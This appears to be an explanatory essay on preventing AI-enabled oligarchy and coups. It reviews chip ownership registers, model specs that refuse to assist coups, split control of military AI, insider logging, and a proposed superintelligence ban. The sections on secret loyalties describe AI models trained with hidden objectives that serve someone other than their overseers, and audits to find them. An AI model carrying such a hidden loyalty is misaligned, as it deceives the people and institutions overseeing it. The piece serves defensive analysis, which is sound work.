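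The field also seems to be growing. *Pathways to Harm*, a unit of BlueDot's AGI strategy course, offers power concentration as an option and includes Forethought's report on coups among its readings. Longview, which advises philanthropists, has asked for research proposals. A grantmaker at Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, wanted ten times as many people doing useful work on the problem by 2027, but expected the first 50 to struggle because so much was still unclear.

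### The wider field

Many more people work on antitrust, corruption and democracy, and some of them already worry about AI companies. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* restates the institute's 2023 argument that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology companies. Carvao (2025) imagines a few oligarchs in 2028 using their exclusive control of the best AI to bypass legislatures, which is close to what Jones fears. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, describe opposition to data centres as a major theme in US politics that crosses party lines, but worry that it distracts people from the power of the companies that use the centres. Campaigners could perhaps turn some of that opposition towards the companies.

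Suppose that a newcomer helps in proportion to how much they enlarge the field. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, one more person adds 2 per cent to a field of 50 but only 0.1 per cent to a field of 1,000, so they do a twentieth as much good in the larger field. Now suppose that 50 people specialise in AI-enabled oligarchy and 10,000 work on antitrust, corruption and democracy. If a tenth of the general work also helps to prevent such an oligarchy, it equals the work of another 1,000 specialists, and the newcomer adds only about 0.1 per cent.

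How much the general work helps depends on the route to oligarchy. A lawyer who stops two leading AI companies from merging makes a dominant first mover less likely, even if she has never heard of the problem. Campaigners who limit political donations make it harder for AI's owners to win over a government gradually. But neither kind of work helps detect hidden loyalties in military robots. Some parts of the problem are therefore much more neglected than others, and a newcomer can't learn much about how neglected any one measure is from the size of the whole field.

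The size of the field also affects comparisons with other dangers. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that power concentration was so much more neglected than preventing human extinction that it could be a hundredth as important and still compete for people's effort. If 30 people work on power concentration and returns diminish as in the example, the claim would require about 3,000 people working to prevent extinction. If the general work on power contributes as much as hundreds more specialists would, that claim is much too strong.

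### Acting before anyone wins

Jones mainly suggests influencing who leads the AI race while others still can. Boards, investors, employees and governments could try to keep reckless people out of charge, which might prevent the first mover from becoming a dictator. But they would have to predict how somebody would behave with far more power than anyone has had before, and OpenAI's board couldn't keep Altman out even after it decided to remove him.

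Forethought would rely less on leaders' character. It recommends strong independent boards and contracts that give the company and the government each a veto over especially dangerous projects. It also wants employees to keep their influence after AI could replace them. They couldn't threaten to strike by then, so they would need to secure that influence in writing while the company still needed them.

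Acting early could also make it easier to share AI companies' profits. In *The AI regulator's toolbox*, Jones (2024) thinks it would be much easier to get companies to commit in advance to sharing enormous profits, such as more than 1 per cent of the world's economic output, than to tax those profits afterwards. With a world economy of $110 trillion, that threshold would be $1.1 trillion a year. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in only about $680 billion, and most of that isn't profit. Companies might well make the promise, because it would cost them almost nothing today. But it would come due only when a company had become rich enough to fight any attempt to collect.

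A universal basic income has the same weakness, so Jones doubts it would last. Foreigners would be even less secure. A company could promise them a share, but they would probably have to enforce that promise in the company's home country, where they couldn't vote. Hadshar adds that people who have lost their incomes may campaign for better handouts when they should campaign for better checks on power. A basic income could prevent a lot of poverty, but it doesn't block any of the routes to oligarchy, and it could make people less willing to object to an oligarchy.

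### Regulators and chips

Regulators often struggle even with companies much weaker than the first mover that Jones fears. He points out in *The AI regulator's toolbox* that the UK's data protection regulator had received reports from companies of 50,000 data breaches likely to put people at risk. It had issued 43 penalties since 2018, fewer than one for every thousand reports. A regulator for AI would also have to compete for experts with AI companies, which pay far more.

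Jones warns that some regulations could make concentration worse. If governments required companies to get a licence before training powerful models, a few companies might end up with most of the market. Protecting whistleblowers carries less of this risk and could expose a plot in time to stop it. In 2024 Jones could find no UK body well suited to receiving whistleblowers' reports about AI. Governments can fix this now, while AI companies still depend on customers, staff and courts.

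Companies also still depend on chips, which makes computing power one of the more promising things to regulate. In 2024 NVIDIA designed 80 to 95 per cent of AI chips, TSMC manufactured 90 per cent of the best ones, and ASML made all of the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the designs of the best chips into silicon. *OHGOOD*, Jones's proposal from May 2024, is for an international non-profit organisation that records who owns these chips:

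1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identifier that is hard to forge and sends it to the register.
2. When somebody sells the chip, the buyer and ideally the seller confirm the transfer, for example within seven days.
3. Cloud companies report who rents their chips, because the company that trains a model may not own any.
4. Inspectors check a random sample of the records.

The register would be public by default. This matters for oligarchy because Hadshar expects it to be hard to find out who has the most computing power. A public register would let journalists and foreign governments see that one company was pulling ahead, although they would still need some way to stop it.

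To make companies comply, Jones suggests an international treaty, domestic fines, sanctions that cut off access to chips, or a deposit of perhaps 5 per cent of a chip's price, returned to the owner over five years. For 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, the deposit would be $200 million. That might persuade a company to keep its records up to date, but it wouldn't deter one that expected to dominate the world economy. Cutting off its chip supply would be a much stronger threat, at least until it had enough chips or could make its own.

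Whoever could cut off the supply of chips would also become powerful. A government might use safety as an excuse to deny chips to a rival's companies and leave its own ahead. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues also warn that governing computing power could create new risks to society. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the US, so that more countries can run advanced AI. This would spread power directly, but it would take years, and the US government would have to allow the chip exports.

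### Rules for models and armies

Since 2025 much of the detailed work on remedies has dealt with coups. Forethought wants AI companies to train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. The companies would put these rules in a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave, and publish as much of it as they safely could. Governments could require the same rules when they buy AI. If this worked, it would restore some of the protection that people lose when machines replace soldiers and officials who could refuse an illegal order.

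The difficulty is deciding who interprets the law. Forethought considers training AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, but the writers might have intentions that nobody else could detect in the text. AI could instead defer to a committee, as people usually defer to a court. But if a supreme court claimed all the powers of the president and legislature, human soldiers would probably ignore it, whereas AI trained to defer completely would help it take over. If AI interpreted the rules itself, somebody might find a loophole. Forethought's best advice is to test the rules on as many strange cases as possible. That should catch many loopholes, but it wouldn't help if a ruler had already changed the law.

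Forethought also proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Defence ministries could put different officers in charge of small groups of weapons, or require several people to approve an order. They could also buy from independent suppliers and fit the weapons with an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. The hard part may be deciding how many weapons are too many for one person to control. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, so the limit might have to be very low. An army that feared losing a war would be tempted to raise it.

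### Finding secret loyalties

A model could appear to follow all these rules while secretly serving someone else. Auditors looking for this need access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the code that produced it and records of who changed that code. AI companies have to grant this access, or governments have to require it. 80,000 Hours says that people can already train AI systems with hidden objectives, though the existing examples are basic and easy to detect.

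Audits could fail if one company were far ahead, because it might know more about hiding a loyalty than anyone else knew about finding one. Companies also have reasons to refuse audits. Jones noted in 2024 that sharing a model's parameters with auditors creates a security risk, and that there were no agreed standards for judging whether auditors were competent.

Hadshar raises the possibility that a well-meaning company might give its military AI a secret loyalty so that it could shut the system down if the government tried to seize power. An audit would remove that safeguard along with the dangerous loyalties, which could leave a government stronger if nothing else restrained it. This is still a poor argument for permitting secret loyalties, since the public couldn't tell which companies meant well.

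AI companies can also make secret loyalties harder to insert. Forethought is most worried about senior executives, who might demand a copy of a model without its usual restrictions. It recommends that companies log how employees use AI internally and check whether each request fits the person's job. A researcher might need to create a secret loyalty to test an audit, but a chief executive would struggle to justify the same request. Forethought also recommends that several people approve projects that use a lot of computing power, and that different teams control different stages of development.

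These checks could also stop a few people from keeping the best AI for themselves. But they would take time, so a company in a close race might drop them. They would also become much weaker if the reviewers were replaced by AI that answered to the executive under review. Forethought suggests asking a team to try to break the safeguards under realistic conditions, which would show whether they worked before anyone needed them.

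### Helping other people keep up

Another way to prevent exclusive access is to give strong AI to people outside the company and the president's circle. Forethought divides this up by what the AI can do:

| What the AI is good at | Who should get it |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible; otherwise groups such as legislators from all parties, auditors and journalists |
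| Hacking | People who defend critical systems first, then others |
| AI research | Employees in several teams, and auditors |
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |

Courts need good AI too, since judges may have to assess evidence that AI produces much faster than people can read it. Hadshar thinks institutions such as the Supreme Court and the press could be more important checks than the public as a whole, and that they will have to use AI to follow events. But if they all used a model from the company they were investigating, it might steer them away from the evidence. They would need models from several suppliers and enough computing power to use them. A legislature could pay for this itself, but journalists would probably depend on companies or donors.

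If Hadshar had to choose one area, she would work on helping people understand what is happening and coordinate a response. AI companies could disclose more about their models, and independent developers could build fact-checking tools. This might help against every route to oligarchy, especially the slow one in which voters don't notice that elections have stopped mattering. Hadshar thinks it would also help against gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence to AI systems, whereas audits for secret loyalties would do little about that.

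A tool that helps citizens organise could also help people organise a coup. People might also ignore these tools, or learn the truth and still care more about a war or their jobs. And once a ruler no longer needed anyone's cooperation, knowing the facts wouldn't be enough to stop them. The tools are therefore most useful early, when the public can still punish a company or vote out a government.

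### Leaders who remove the safeguards

Almost all of these measures constrain people who may later become powerful enough to remove them. For example, an executive can delete logs, and a president can dismiss inspectors. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to taking power, but still expects them to reduce the risk substantially.

Some safeguards need more than one person's consent to remove. A chief executive can't abolish government oversight, and a president can't easily change restrictions that a company has built into the AI it supplies. Removing a safeguard can also warn other people, particularly if it was cheap and everybody understood its purpose. Many leaders might never plan a coup unless they saw an easy opportunity, so even weak safeguards could prevent some attempts.

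This reasoning works best while companies and governments can still resist each other. It works much less well if they ally, because those meant to check each other would then share an interest in removing the safeguards.

### Whether to work on this now

80,000 Hours ranks this among the most pressing problems in the world, but for now it advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, unless they are well placed to help. Part of the reason is that bad work could backfire. Publishing a detailed account of how to seize power might give somebody the idea, and telling powerful groups that their rivals are plotting might lead them to act first. Measures against one group can also strengthen another. For example, government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a chief executive harder but may make one by a president easier.

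These are good reasons to choose projects carefully. Audits and transparency are harder to misuse than detailed plans for a coup, and people can write about power concentration without accusing anyone of plotting. Keeping the risk in mind could also demand a lot of an engineer or official whose ordinary work affects who controls AI. But if everyone waited for a safer time to start, the people the safeguards were meant to restrain might become too powerful before the safeguards were in place.

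One critic thought the 80,000 Hours profile had left out the best option, a ban on superintelligence until people knew how to make it safe. This would block the routes to power that depend on one actor getting far ahead, and also reduce the risk of AI taking over. The reply was that AI might concentrate power dangerously well before it became superintelligent, so governments might have to ban human-level AI too, and perhaps stop AI development quite soon. The critic thought this made little difference, because human-level AI could quickly build something more capable, so a ban on superintelligence would have to cover human-level AI anyway.

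A ban would need rival states to agree and to check on each other, and a register of chips could help with the checking. If some states cheated, the ban might leave only a few secret projects with advanced AI. Governments could still pursue a ban alongside the other measures, most of which would be useful if the ban failed.

Almost everybody would lose from an AI-enabled oligarchy, including most people who are powerful now, which is the best reason to think prevention could succeed. A senator, a general and the head of the second-best AI company would all have to give up power to the winner. If they agreed on limits before they knew who would win, each could help enforce those limits against the others.

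Hadshar is less confident that elites would act in time. She points out that human extinction would be bad for them too, yet they disagree about how much to do to prevent it. They might not be able to tell an ordinary corrupt deal from one that would permanently take away their power. Some might not mind losing power, because their investments could make them far richer than they are today, and the winners could afford to pay off anyone who objected.
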